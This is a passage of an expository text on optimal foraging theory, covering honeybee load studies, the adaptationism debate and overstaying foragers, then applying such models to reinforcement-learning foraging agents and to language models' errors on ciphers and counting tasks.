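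The birds stayed longer when travel took longer, as the marginal value theorem predicts. But Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, reports that individual stays fell on both sides of the predicted time and were more often too long than too short.

Stephens finds strong support for the direction of the effect, counting evidence from more than 60 species, including spiders, wasps, birds and mammals. Researchers still find the effect, as in *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons*, where pigeons fed on two platforms. Pigeons with one platform on the ground and the other high up stayed longer on the ground platform during the first visit of a session than pigeons whose platforms were level with each other.

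Correctly predicting the direction of a change in behaviour is a fairly weak test of a currency, however. Many animals that maximise nothing in particular would also stay longer after a harder journey, for example because they needed a rest. A stronger test uses a situation in which two plausible currencies predict clearly different behaviour.

### Why honeybees go home half empty

A worker honeybee collects nectar in her crop, a pouch that holds it until she gets back to the hive. Bees often fly home with the crop partly full, even when the flowers still have plenty of nectar. Models that count only the time spent can't explain this, because a bee whose yield isn't declining seems to have no reason to stop.

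Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, considered the weight of the nectar. A loaded bee uses more energy in flight, about 1 per cent more for every milligram she carries, so each load makes every later flight between flowers more expensive. They then compared two currencies. If $G$ is the energy in the nectar, $C$ the energy the bee spends on the trip and $T$ the time for the whole cycle, including unloading in the hive, the two are

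$$\text{rate} = \frac{G-C}{T}, \qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{G-C}{C}$$

A bee could maximise either the energy she delivers per second (rate) or the energy she delivers per joule she burns (efficiency).

Given the study's average measurements and 20 seconds of flight between flowers, its equations predict that a load of 55 flowers, about a full crop, maximises the rate, while a load of 19 maximises efficiency.

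| | Going home after 19 flowers | Going home after 55 flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Net energy delivered | 174 J | 496 J |
| Energy spent | 17 J | 57 J |
| Length of the cycle | 869 s | 2,021 s |
| Rate | 200 mW | 245 mW |
| Efficiency | just under 10 | 8.7 |

The researchers trained twelve marked bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 metres from their hive. Each flower held a microlitre of sugar solution, worth about 10 joules, which the researchers refilled after every visit. A sliding cover let them control how long a bee had to fly before she could land on the next flower, and they gave each bee a different average flight time, from about 4 seconds to about 50. They watched eight trips in a row and used the data from the last four.

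The bees' loads were close to what the efficiency model predicted. The researchers made separate predictions for each bee from her own flight, feeding and hive times. The rate model's predictions were far too high (a paired test gave $t = 8.54$, $P < 0.001$), while the efficiency model's predictions didn't differ significantly from the observed loads ($t = 0.43$). With only twelve bees, though, the test could have missed a real difference. On the study's regression line, a bee predicted to visit 10 flowers visited about 15, and one predicted to visit 40 visited about 35. So the bees' loads varied less than the efficiency model predicted, even if the average was right.

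The efficiency model used energy expenditures from earlier measurements of bees in flight and was not tuned to fit the data. When Schmid-Hempel and colleagues doubled or halved these values, it still fit the data better than the rate model. Leaving out the time in the hive made the rate model's predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the efficiency model's.

To explain why a bee would save energy at the expense of time, the researchers pointed to evidence that a worker's capacity for flight declines with the amount of flying she has done, not with age as such. If she can use only a fixed amount of energy $K$ on flight in her lifetime, her lifetime delivery is $K$ times her efficiency, so the colony should benefit most if she maximises efficiency. If she had a fixed number of hours instead, her lifetime delivery would be those hours times her rate. In 1987 Alasdair Houston,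 one of the three, proposed a more general currency, the total net energy gained in a day. It resembles efficiency when the animal runs out of energy first, and rate when it runs out of time first.

The researchers used facts about the bee's body to set the constraints, but they inferred what she maximises from her behaviour alone, by checking which prediction her loads matched. She might sense her energy use, or just go home when flying begins to feel heavy, and the study doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

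The conclusion also depends on the constraints, and a later experiment challenged one of them. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports that bees with the same weight in their crops used more energy when the food arrived faster. It attributes this to motivation, which increases with the richness of the source and affects the bees' energy use more than weight does. If that is right, going home early saves less energy than the efficiency model assumes. Josué Núñez had already suggested another explanation in 1982, that bees return early to exchange information in the hive, since a bee that stays away too long misses news of better flowers. The rate model still fails, but that doesn't establish that bees maximise efficiency, because the comparison covered only two currencies.

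### The phenotypic gambit

All of this assumes that selection can get an animal to the best strategy in the set, but genetics could prevent it. Behavioural ecologists handle this problem by proceeding as if the simplest possible genetic system controlled the behaviour, an approach the biologist Alan Grafen named the phenotypic gambit in 1984. In this system, each strategy has its own gene variant, offspring inherit their parent's strategy exactly, and there is enough mutation to give every strategy a chance to spread.

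Under these assumptions, the replicator equation from the previous section describes the population. Mutation can reintroduce any strategy that disappears, so the population ends up with a strategy that no alternative in the set can beat. The researcher can then compare strategies by their payoffs without modelling the genetics. This is a gambit because leaving out the genetics simplifies the analysis, but the conclusions can be wrong if the genetic details matter.

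The way a trait is inherited can prevent selection from making everyone the best type, as with sickle-cell disease. In places with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant do best, because they are protected against malaria and don't have sickle-cell disease. But when two of them have children, on average a quarter of the children inherit two copies and have the disease, and another quarter inherit none and are unprotected. An optimality model that treated "one copy" as a strategy would wrongly predict that everyone has one copy.

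For most foraging behaviour, nobody knows which genes are involved, so researchers can rarely check the phenotypic gambit directly. A good match between prediction and behaviour is some evidence that genetics didn't prevent the optimal behaviour from evolving. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the currency, the constraints, the strategy set or the gambit might be wrong.

### Rules of thumb

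Eliassen (2009) points out that a forager following the marginal value theorem needs to know both its current intake rate and the average for the habitat. Neither is easy to estimate. Food arrives in lumps, at random, so a bird that has found nothing for ten seconds may be in an empty patch or just unlucky. To know the average, the bird must either learn about the habitat or inherit an expectation about it.

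Animals can do quite well without solving this problem if they follow a rule of thumb. One rule is to leave every patch after a fixed time. Another is to leave after a certain time without finding anything, which biologists call the giving-up time.

In the mixed habitat where half the patches start at 1 unit per step and half at 2, a forager that always stays for 86 steps doesn't need to measure its intake or compare anything. It averages 0.636 units per step, against 0.666 for a forager that follows the theorem perfectly. The fixed rule therefore achieves 96 per cent of the maximum, and it might do better overall once we subtract the energy used by the brain tissue that the better rule needs. But a small difference in intake can hide a large difference in behaviour, since the forager that follows the theorem stays 41 steps in poor patches and 110 in rich ones.

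To identify a rule, a researcher therefore needs situations in which it goes wrong, or at least departs from the optimum. Under the theorem, a forager should respond to the average travel time in its environment, not to the length of its last trip. Nonacs's review describes an experiment in which Innes Cuthill and colleagues varied starlings' travel time from trip to trip. The starlings stayed longer in a patch after a longer trip, and pigeons did the same in a similar experiment.

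If travel times change slowly in nature, the last trip is a reasonable guide to the average, and a bird that relies on it will look optimal in any experiment with a constant travel time. Cowie's test therefore could not have distinguished such a bird from one that uses the average. The optimality account still explains why the rule is good enough to persist, while the results with mixed travel times show what the rule is. This is again Mayr's distinction between ultimate and proximate causes.

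### The dispute over adaptationism

Some biologists thought the approach was not rigorous enough. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of dividing an organism into traits and inventing a use for each. The title refers to the tapering triangular spaces below the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Putting a dome on rounded arches creates these spaces, and the artists made use of them. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might wrongly suppose the architect wanted the spaces for the mosaics.

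Traits can also arise as by-products of how a body grows, or by chance. Gould and Lewontin complained that adaptationists rarely considered these origins, replaced each failed adaptive explanation with another, and explained traits that seemed imperfect as compromises between competing demands.

Gould and Lewontin's example from animal behaviour was David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near a nest while the real male was away, once before the eggs were laid and again later. The returning male attacked the dummy, and sometimes his mate, much more at first than on later occasions. Barash explained that a male loses most from a rival before the eggs are laid, when he could end up raising another bird's young. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the male had simply recognised the dummy by the second visit. They noted that the obvious control was to show a male the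 dummy for the first time after the eggs had been laid.

According to UC Santa Cruz's *Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses*, the criticism set off a flurry of work in behavioural ecology, especially on optimal foraging. Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith gave the fullest reply in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (1990). They argued that researchers assume optimality to get a prediction, and that the experiment tests the rest of the model (the strategy set, the currency and the constraints) rather than whether animals are optimal.

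Parker studied male dung flies, which wait at fresh dung for females. The longer a male mates, the more eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds fewer, and he isn't looking for another female in the meantime. The marginal value theorem, which predicts when a forager should leave a patch of food, therefore applies, with the female as the patch. It predicted that mating would last about 40 minutes, and the flies averaged about 36. Parker and Maynard Smith would take this to suggest that the model has the main trade-offs roughly right and is missing something small, not that the flies are 90 per cent optimal.

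The reply is a good answer to the charge that researchers assume what they set out to prove, but a weaker one to the charge that they can always try another story. If optimality is never in question, a researcher can keep replacing currencies until one fits, and the fit of the last one is weak evidence that the animal maximises it. The bee study, unlike the stuffed bluebird study, has a fairly good defence against this second charge. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues did try a second currency when the usual one failed, but they took the numbers from other people's measurements and gave a physiological reason for the choice. Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel (1986) then examined how travel time and nectar flow affect the load in *Central-place foraging in honey bees*.

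Even after a successful test, the behaviour could still be one of Gould and Lewontin's by-products. A match with the model's predictions shows that the behaviour has the benefits of the assumed currency, but it doesn't prove that selection favoured the behaviour for those benefits. The case is stronger when the match is detailed and the behaviour changes with the constraints as predicted, because we wouldn't expect a by-product to track the optimum as it shifts.

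### Animals that stay too long

If animals' errors were purely random, they would leave patches too early about as often as too late. Nonacs looked at 26 studies that could be compared with the marginal value theorem. In 23 of them, the animals' leaving times differed from the theorem's predictions. Animals mostly stayed too long in 19 studies and typically left too soon in only two. In seven further studies, the behaviour couldn't have matched the theorem exactly, but Nonacs couldn't determine the direction of the error.

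A consistent error suggests that the models lack something. Nonacs proposed that the currency was too narrow, because a foraging animal also has to avoid predators and may be looking for mates, and its best choice depends on how hungry it is. To test the effect of these factors, Nonacs simulated a forager with energy reserves between 0 and 50 that starves at zero. At each step it either searches its patch or moves on. Some patches hide predators, so the longer the forager has gone without meeting one, the safer its patch probably is. If it moves, it has a 5 per cent chance of dying on the way, and it doesn't know how safe the new patch will be.

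Nonacs worked backwards from the last step to calculate the best choice for every combination of reserves, remaining food and danger, and then simulated 20,000 foragers. Under the best strategy, foragers always stayed in a patch at least as long as the marginal value theorem predicts, and in most conditions they stayed longer in at least some patches. Under the standard settings, foragers that followed the theorem achieved 21 per cent of the best strategy's fitness if fitness depended only on survival, and 78 per cent if they were feeding young. When Nonacs removed the extra danger of travelling and made every patch equally risky, these figures rose to 98 and 99 per cent.

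This explains the direction of the error in the wild, but many of the 26 studies took place in laboratories, where there were no predators. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, simulations put the best stay at 89 seconds when travel was short and 147 seconds when it was long. The rats overstayed in every condition, although their first visits in a session were about right or too short. Later visits grew until some were nearly twice the best length. The rats gained no safety from staying, so the direct benefit in Nonacs's model can't be why they overstayed.

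Tim Fawcett, John McNamara and Alasdair Houston have offered a different kind of explanation. Natural environments are too varied for selection to shape a separate response to every situation an animal might meet. Selection acts on general decision rules, and a rule spreads if it does well on average over all the situations in which animals use it. If $q(e)$ is how often situation $e$ occurs and $W(m,e)$ is the fitness that rule $m$ brings in it, selection favours the available rule with the highest value of

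$$\sum_e q(e)\,W(m,e)$$

No single term in this sum has to be at its maximum. Suppose that half the habitats in the worked example have travel times of 50 steps and half have 100, and that the forager can't tell which it is in. If fitness is proportional to the rate of gain, the best fixed stay is about 98 steps, which lowers the forager's rate of gain by less than 1 per cent in either habitat compared with the best stay for that habitat. A biologist who tested the forager only where travel takes 50 steps would find that it overstays by 12 steps, and one who tested it only where travel takes 100 would find that it leaves 17 steps early. Either biologist would be wrong to conclude from this correct observation that selection had failed to optimise the behaviour.

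On this view, a laboratory rat in the box follows a rule that selection shaped in a different environment. The rule might lead it to stay put because leaving cover was dangerous for its ancestors, even though leaving is harmless now. If the surroundings change enough, a good rule can even become seriously harmful, which biologists call an evolutionary trap.

Given this argument, the strategies in an optimality model should be rules that an animal could plausibly follow, and the constraints should describe the range of environments in which the rule evolved. This makes the models more realistic but also harder to refute, since for almost any odd behaviour someone can imagine a past environment in which the rule behind it was advantageous. Gould and Lewontin's complaint therefore applies fully unless the researcher specifies the rule and the environment before looking at the behaviour. Much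 of the information about wild animals' past environments is lost, but biologists can estimate those environments from present habitats, or breed fast-reproducing species under controlled conditions and see which rules evolve.

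## Optimality models applied to trained foraging agents

A researcher who applies a foraging model to a trained agent can compare the currency that the model assumes with what training really rewarded.

### Two patches in a simulated field

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2023), Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues trained artificial foragers and compared their behavior with the marginal value theorem. Under this theorem, a forager should leave a patch when the patch's current yield falls to the average for the habitat.

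The agents foraged in a flat simulated world, 32 metres on each side, that contained two half-spheres 4 metres across. These were the patches. An agent earned reward only inside a patch, and the reward fell with every step it spent there:

$$r(n) = \tfrac{1}{30}\,e^{-0.01n}$$

$n$ is the number of steps the agent has spent in this patch since it was last in the other one. Entering one patch immediately restored the other to its full yield, but leaving a patch and returning without entering the other did not restore its yield. The yield falls by about 1 per cent per step, as in the worked example of the previous section.

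The agent sensed the world through 24 rays, each returning the type, colour and distance of the first thing it hit. Patches darkened from white to black as they were depleted, so the agent could see their current yield. The network also received its previous action and reward as inputs, unlike the standard policy described earlier, which never receives the reward. A recurrent layer of 256 units gave the agent a memory by carrying information from one step to the next.

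Wispinski and colleagues used a model-free learning algorithm to train twelve agents for 120 million steps each, with a new distance between 5 and 12 metres in every game. They then tested each agent in 50 games at each of 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres.

On average, the agents stayed in a patch for about 122 steps and took about 58 to reach the next one. Each extra metre between patches lengthened the stay by 9.6 steps (standard error 0.87). The theorem predicts an effect in this direction, and Cowie found one in great tits. Wispinski and colleagues state the effect backwards in one later sentence, but their regression is clear. As with the great tits, this result alone is a weak test of what the agents maximise.

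### Discounting and the late departures

The agents stayed in patches too long by the theorem's standard. The researchers took the reward per step that each agent actually earned as the average for its habitat, and calculated the best leaving time as the point when the patch's yield would fall to that level. The agents left 15.8 steps later than this (standard error 2.7). Most of the animals in Nonacs's review also stayed too long.

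But the theorem assumes that a forager maximises its long-run average rate of gain, whereas the agent was trained to maximise discounted reward. Training, like most reinforcement learning, multiplied each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 58 steps away counts for 56 per cent of its value. An agent that leaves a patch gives up immediate reward for later reward in a richer patch, so discounting makes leaving less attractive and lengthens the optimal time to stay in a patch.

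We can work out by how much. Let $D$ be the travel time, write $\delta = -\ln\gamma$, and let $V$ be the discounted value of arriving at a fresh patch, including everything the agent earns afterwards. If the agent always stays for time $T$,

$$V(T) = \frac{\int_0^T e^{-\delta s}\,r(s)\,ds}{1-e^{-\delta(T+D)}}$$

and it should leave when

$$r(T) = \delta\,e^{-\delta D}\,V(T)$$

The left-hand side is what the agent gains by staying a moment longer. The right-hand side is what it loses by arriving at the fresh patch a moment later. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches the average rate of gain, which gives the marginal value theorem again. For patches that decay at this rate and are 50 steps apart, the formula gives:

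| Discount factor | Best stay |
|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 86 steps |
| 0.999 | 88 steps |
| 0.995 | 96 steps |
| 0.99 | 109 steps |

Wispinski and colleagues calculated the discounted optimum by simulation. At each level of depletion, they compared leaving at once with staying one more step, followed in both cases by 5,000 steps of alternating between feeding and travel. The optimum was the length of stay at which the two choices were equally good. On average, the agents left only 0.9 steps later than this optimum (standard error 2.8, $p = 0.74$).

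The researchers had also trained three agents at each of four discount factors. As predicted, agents with higher discount factors left closer to the undiscounted optimum. The overstay shrank by about 2.8 steps for every 0.001 added to the discount factor. In the table, the best stay shrinks by about 2.5 steps per 0.001 between 0.99 and 0.995.

The discount factor came from the training settings, so it was not chosen to fit the agents' behaviour. This matters because a fit obtained by adjusting the model is weak evidence. An ecologist who finds that animals stay too long can add a danger of travelling or a preference for immediate food to the model, then choose its strength to remove the misfit. Wispinski and colleagues note that people overstay in computerised foraging tasks, and that allowing for discounting or attitude to risk removes much of the discrepancy, yet mushroom gatherers in the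 wild seem to leave when a model without discounting predicts. This difference is hard to explain because a gatherer's discount factor, unlike a trained agent's, can't be looked up.

The agents' discount factors, by contrast, were fixed before training. If discounting had accounted for only two extra steps, most of the 15.8-step misfit would have remained, and the researchers could not have adjusted the factors to remove it. (Strictly, discounting changes the model's currency rather than its constraints, but the same caution applies to both.) Ecologists can partly guard against such adjustments by measuring the added quantity separately, as Schmid-Hempel and colleagues did when they took figures for the energy used in flight from earlier work.

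However, a non-significant difference among twelve agents doesn't prove that they forage optimally, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 steps too early to 7 too late. The average also hides errors in opposite directions, because the agents stayed significantly too long at 6 and 8 metres and left significantly too soon at 12. Ten metres was the only distance at which they didn't differ significantly from the discounted optimum. They adjusted too little to distance, much as the honeybees' loads varied less than the efficiency model predicted.

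One possible reason is the flat peak in the earlier worked example, where staying 16 steps too long reduces the average gain by less than 1 per cent. Over the whole range of training distances, a policy that adjusts only partly for distance could do almost as well as one that adjusts fully. Nobody has tested this explanation on these agents.

The comparison also calculates the best leaving time from each agent's own travel time. An agent that travels unnecessarily slowly between patches therefore has a later best leaving time, and it can leave at that time yet earn less than a faster agent would. The result supports discounted reward as a good as-if objective for the decision to leave, given how the agent travels, but doesn't show that the whole policy is optimal.

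### Activity that tracks the patch

Wispinski and colleagues then looked inside one trained agent, and report consistent results from several others. They started from a standard account of animal decisions, in which evidence for an action builds up until it reaches a threshold and the animal acts. Recordings from the cingulate cortex of monkeys in a foraging task fit this account. The cells' activity rose during a visit to a patch, and rose faster when the monkey was going to leave early.

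The researchers grouped the agent's 3,790 patch visits by the distance between patches, then split each group into quarters by how soon the agent left. In one recurrent unit, activity climbed faster on visits that ended sooner, and this difference held for 19 consecutive steps. When the patches were further apart, the activity climbed further before the agent left, but no more slowly. In the monkeys, longer journeys changed both how fast the activity climbed and how far it climbed.

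The resemblance is fairly loose. At the 20th step of a visit, the correlation between the unit's rate of climb and the visit's quarter was −0.12, which accounts for under 2 per cent of the variation. If a fixed threshold triggered departures, activity at the moment of leaving should have been the same for early and late ones, but in a broader pattern of activity across the layer, it differed significantly between most quarters. Wispinski and colleagues don't claim that accumulation is the agents' mechanism. An agent that can see the patch's colour could instead leave when the patch reaches a certain shade, and choose a darker shade when the journey is longer.

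A later experiment suggests when agents should learn to accumulate evidence. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained agents to judge whether a cloud of flickering dots was drifting left or right. In about 73 per cent of the recurrent units, activity built up at a rate that depended on how clearly the dots moved. Agents without a recurrent layer could do the task but seemed to rely on a single striking frame. Agents trained only on noiseless dots could also do it, but on average they were no more accurate than a single frame allows.

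This is consistent with selection pressure, because combining several frames earns more reward only if single frames can mislead. The foraging agents saw a colour that showed the yield exactly, so there was less pressure in training to accumulate evidence. The dot experiment also shows that behaviour can reveal little about mechanism, since the researchers note that a decision-maker who waits for one unusually clear frame can produce much the same pattern of speed and accuracy as one who adds up the evidence.

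Even if the foraging agent accumulates evidence, that wouldn't show that it represents an objective. A unit that tracks how depleted the patch is, or how close the agent is to leaving, represents the state of the patch or of the decision, not an outcome that the agent steers towards. An agent that tracked depletion accurately and responded to it by a fixed rule could produce the same recordings. In addition, the recurrent layer feeds both the policy and a "critic", which estimates future reward during training, so some of the activity may only support the critic's estimates and have no effect on when the agent leaves.

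To find out, a researcher would have to alter the activity and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) did this with patches made of words. They asked five small language models to name as many animals as possible. Like people, the models named animals in clusters, such as several sea animals followed by several pets.

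For four of the models, the researchers used a method that translates activity partway through the network into the words the model is likely to produce. They took the top 25 words and counted the animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. The models became more likely to switch category as this count fell. In three of the four models, the count predicted switching better than the total number of animals left in the category. Shifting the activity in certain directions made the models switch more or less often.

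This is better evidence that a patch is represented than we have for the foraging agent, because the researchers changed the behaviour by changing the activity. But they didn't propose a currency or calculate the best moment to switch, so we can't tell from the study whether the models search efficiently, or what objective, if any, the switching serves.

### Does good foraging need a world model?

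Fonseca and colleagues attribute near-optimal foraging to a separate component, absent from Wispinski's agents, that learns a model of the world. They compared three algorithms in a two-dimensional game with patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. DreamerV2 learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined play, while PPO and R2D2 are model-free.

The researchers trained each algorithm three times, for 1.5 million steps, without tuning any settings. R2D2 showed no sign of learning, so they left it out of the tests. For the other two, they kept the policy that had achieved the highest score in any training game and played it 25 times on each of the four maps.

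DreamerV2 scored higher than PPO on every map, and its scores varied less. It typically stayed in a patch for about as long as the theorem predicted, though a little too long on at least three maps. PPO stayed far too long. On all four maps, the predicted stay fell outside the middle half of PPO's actual stays, and PPO stayed longest on the map with the closest patches, where it should have left soonest. PPO also wandered between patches, while DreamerV2 mostly took direct routes.

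Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate, rather than reward maximisation alone, drives efficient leaving. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which agents without a separate world model left at close to the right time on average. A recurrent network may learn some model of its world without a dedicated component, a possibility several theorems address, but the earlier result at least shows that good leaving times don't require a component like DreamerV2's.

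The amount of training may explain most of the difference, since Wispinski's agents trained for 80 times as many steps. DreamerV2's world model lets it learn more from each step, because its policy can train on experience the model generates, so its advantage should be largest when training is short. PPO's scores had been rising during training, and it is unknown where they would have levelled off. PPO's untuned settings may also have lowered its scores, because they left out the bonus for trying varied actions that many PPO users include.

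Three training runs per algorithm are also very few. The 25 test games on each map don't make up for this, because they rerun a saved policy instead of testing newly trained agents. Choosing a policy by its best single game is risky when some maps are richer than others, because the highest score may reflect an easy map as much as a good policy.

Another problem is that Fonseca and colleagues calculated the best stays by assuming that an agent takes the direct route at one square per step. On that assumption, the best stay is about 24 steps on the map with the closest patches and 40 on the map with the most distant. For an agent that takes 50 steps to travel between patches, it would be 86. Some of PPO's overstaying may therefore have been a reasonable response to its slow travel, which Wispinski and colleagues would have taken into account. But slow travel doesn't explain why PPO stayed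 longest where the patches were closest, because its routes got longer as the distance grew.

Fonseca and colleagues also compared the agents with the undiscounted optimum, although DreamerV2 had a discount factor of 0.995. This makes little difference here because the journeys are so short that discounting lengthens the best stay by less than two steps on any map.

The evidence that DreamerV2 uses its world model to decide when to leave is indirect. The researchers ran the model forward for 50 steps and turned its predictions into images, which showed the patch darkening and the layout of the map. So the agent had information about depletion. But unlike PlaNet, which compares possible futures before it acts, DreamerV2 simulates futures only in training, and in this study only 15 steps at a time. In play, its policy picks each action directly from its current internal state. Following the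 theorem's rule doesn't require a forecast either, only the current yield and a threshold that suits the distance. A better test would be to train all the agents until their scores stop rising, then disrupt the world model's predictions in the trained DreamerV2 agent and see whether its leaving times change.

Longer training seems to help model-free agents. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents with a recurrent layer for 3 billion steps in ForageWorld, a large grid with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. The agents first explored in widening loops and later went straight back to patches they had found. They preferred patches where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. Agents without a recurrent layer often got stuck in small loops and died sooner.

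The researchers could use the recurrent layer to estimate an agent's past or future position up to 50 to 100 steps away, but only if training had included an extra task of predicting the agent's own position. Without that task, the estimates were no better than chance, although the agents moved in much the same way. The readable map of positions therefore came from the task the researchers had added, not from the model-free training that produced the planning-like behaviour.

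ForageWorld also shows that the obvious currency can be misleading. Its agents earned reward for keeping their health, food, water and energy above half, and eating beyond that earned nothing extra. Successful agents ate about once every 95 steps. An ecologist who assumed they were maximising food per step would probably have called them poor foragers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues didn't calculate optimal leaving times, so it isn't known how close the agents came to the best policy for their actual reward.

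A world model should be most useful where patches recover slowly. In Wispinski's environment, the other patch was always full when the agent arrived, so the agent did not need to remember that patch's condition. Zeraati (2025) analysed patches that take time to refill and found that the best policies use a model of the environment and collect more reward than leaving by the marginal value rule. The forager has to consider how long ago it emptied the other patches, because even if it leaves at the right time, the next patch may still be empty.

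## Explaining language models by the task they were trained on

Language models don't forage, but most of their training rewards something just as definite as the food in a simulated field, namely accurate prediction of the next word. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked what habits this would leave in a model that people later use for something else, such as arithmetic or code-breaking. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-word prediction.)

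### From the training task to a prediction

McCoy and colleagues call their approach teleological, from the Greek *telos*, meaning goal. They adapted it from the psychologist John Anderson's 1990 rational analysis, which explains features of human thought by working out what problem the mind has to solve. Anderson defines the problem by the system's goal, its environment and the limits on what it can compute. For a language model, these are the training task (next-word prediction), the training data (Internet text) and the architecture (a neural network). The goal corresponds to the currency in an optimality model, and the environment and computational limits correspond to the constraints.

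The approach is most informative when a system does a job it didn't develop to do. Human back pain, for example, is easier to understand once we know that our spines evolved from those of animals that walked on four legs. McCoy and colleagues looked for similar effects of training in language models, though they accept Gould and Lewontin's warning that such explanations can mislead. They left out instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests, because it is much shorter than the training on next-word prediction.

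They predicted that a model would do better at tasks that are common in Internet text than at equally simple rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They expected the likelihood of the question to matter too, but less. The prediction about answers comes from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

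The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the question. The second measures how common that answer is as text, regardless of the question. If only one answer can be right, as in decoding a cipher, every other answer should have a fit of zero, so how common it is shouldn't matter. But a network that learns the cipher from examples learns it imperfectly, so it gives wrong answers a fit slightly above zero.

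Suppose the correct sentence fits the coded message 1,000 times better than some wrong sentence. If the wrong sentence is 100 times more common, the correct one is still 10 times more probable, but if the wrong sentence is a million times more common, it is 1,000 times more probable than the correct one. McCoy and colleagues expect the network to behave roughly as if it performed this calculation, because its training rewards the same result, but they don't claim that it actually does the calculation.

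### Ciphers and counting

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13, called rot-13, is common online because people use it to hide puzzle hints. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news service, made less likely versions by swapping in improbable words of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make very unlikely versions. A shift cipher works letter by letter, so shuffling the words shouldn't make decoding harder.

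GPT-4, one of the leading models of 2023, decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences and 13 per cent of the very unlikely ones. Its mistakes were often fluent. Given a message with a shift of 12 that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The researchers tested GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on eleven tasks in all, using simple prompts. Some of GPT-4's results, including one that Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, were:

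| Task | What varied | Likely or common version | Unlikely or rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Counting letters | The answer (30 or 29) | 97% | 17% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | The sentence to encode | 21% | 11% |

The predictions follow from the training task, and few people would have guessed that a model could count to 30 but not to 29. But they give only the direction of each effect, like the prediction that great tits stay longer after a longer journey. Predicting the figures 51 and 13 would require measuring how well the model had learned the cipher.

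A preference for likely answers is also not peculiar to next-word predictors. A person reading a smudged letter fills the gaps with words that make sense. What is harder to explain without the training data is which things GPT-4 found easy. It did well at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and badly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. It also did better with rot-13 than with a shift of 2, which is about 60 times rarer in Internet text. (That comparison isn't perfect, since shifting by 13 twice returns the original letter, so the same table serves for encoding and decoding.)

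Experimenters can also set the frequency of a task. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights, trained on ordinary text with two artificial tasks mixed in at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. This supports the claim that frequency in the training data matters, and shows that its effect depends on the model's size. A prediction from the data alone could therefore be right for one model and wrong for a larger one.

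None of this shows what objective GPT-4 had, if any. When someone asked it to decode a message, it usually tried to, and the training task explains where it went wrong. Treating GPT-4 as if its objective were to produce likely text is useful for predicting those errors, but it would be a poor description of the rest of its behavior.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. The next month, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) published the results of running some of the earlier tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* The model decoded 92 per cent of the messages whose answers were most likely and 47 per cent of those whose answers were least likely.

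The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared with o1, though partly because it scored close to 100 per cent on both. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9 against 100 per cent), but its chain of thought was much longer when it used the second letters.

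McCoy and colleagues consider these results consistent with the teleological approach, since o1's training rewarded reasoning and probably also included a great deal of next-word prediction. But they had said beforehand that the new training might or might not remove the old effects. Either outcome would have fit the approach, so the study is better evidence about o1 than about whether the approach works. It would have been riskier to predict how much of the gap a given amount of reasoning training should remove.

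No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, and the figures for GPT-4 and o1 don't show what current models can do. *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decryption problems, is a fairly similar test. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 26 per cent on it, against 10 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company. R1's scores on the nine ciphers ranged from less than 1 per cent to 73 per cent. So reasoning training helps with ciphers, though very unevenly, but the scores aren't separated by how likely the answers were.

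Researchers still disagree about what reasoning models do. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suggests that they retrieve approximate matches from their training text, and that the chain of thought helps them find the right one. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI responds to an earlier report by Apple researchers that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on certain puzzles. He blames a quirk of training that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. McCoy's cipher test could help to check Kambhampati's suggestion. If he is right, reasoning models should still decode likely answers more easily than unlikely ones, while a model that applies the cipher reliably should do equally well on both.

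### Why true text can produce false statements

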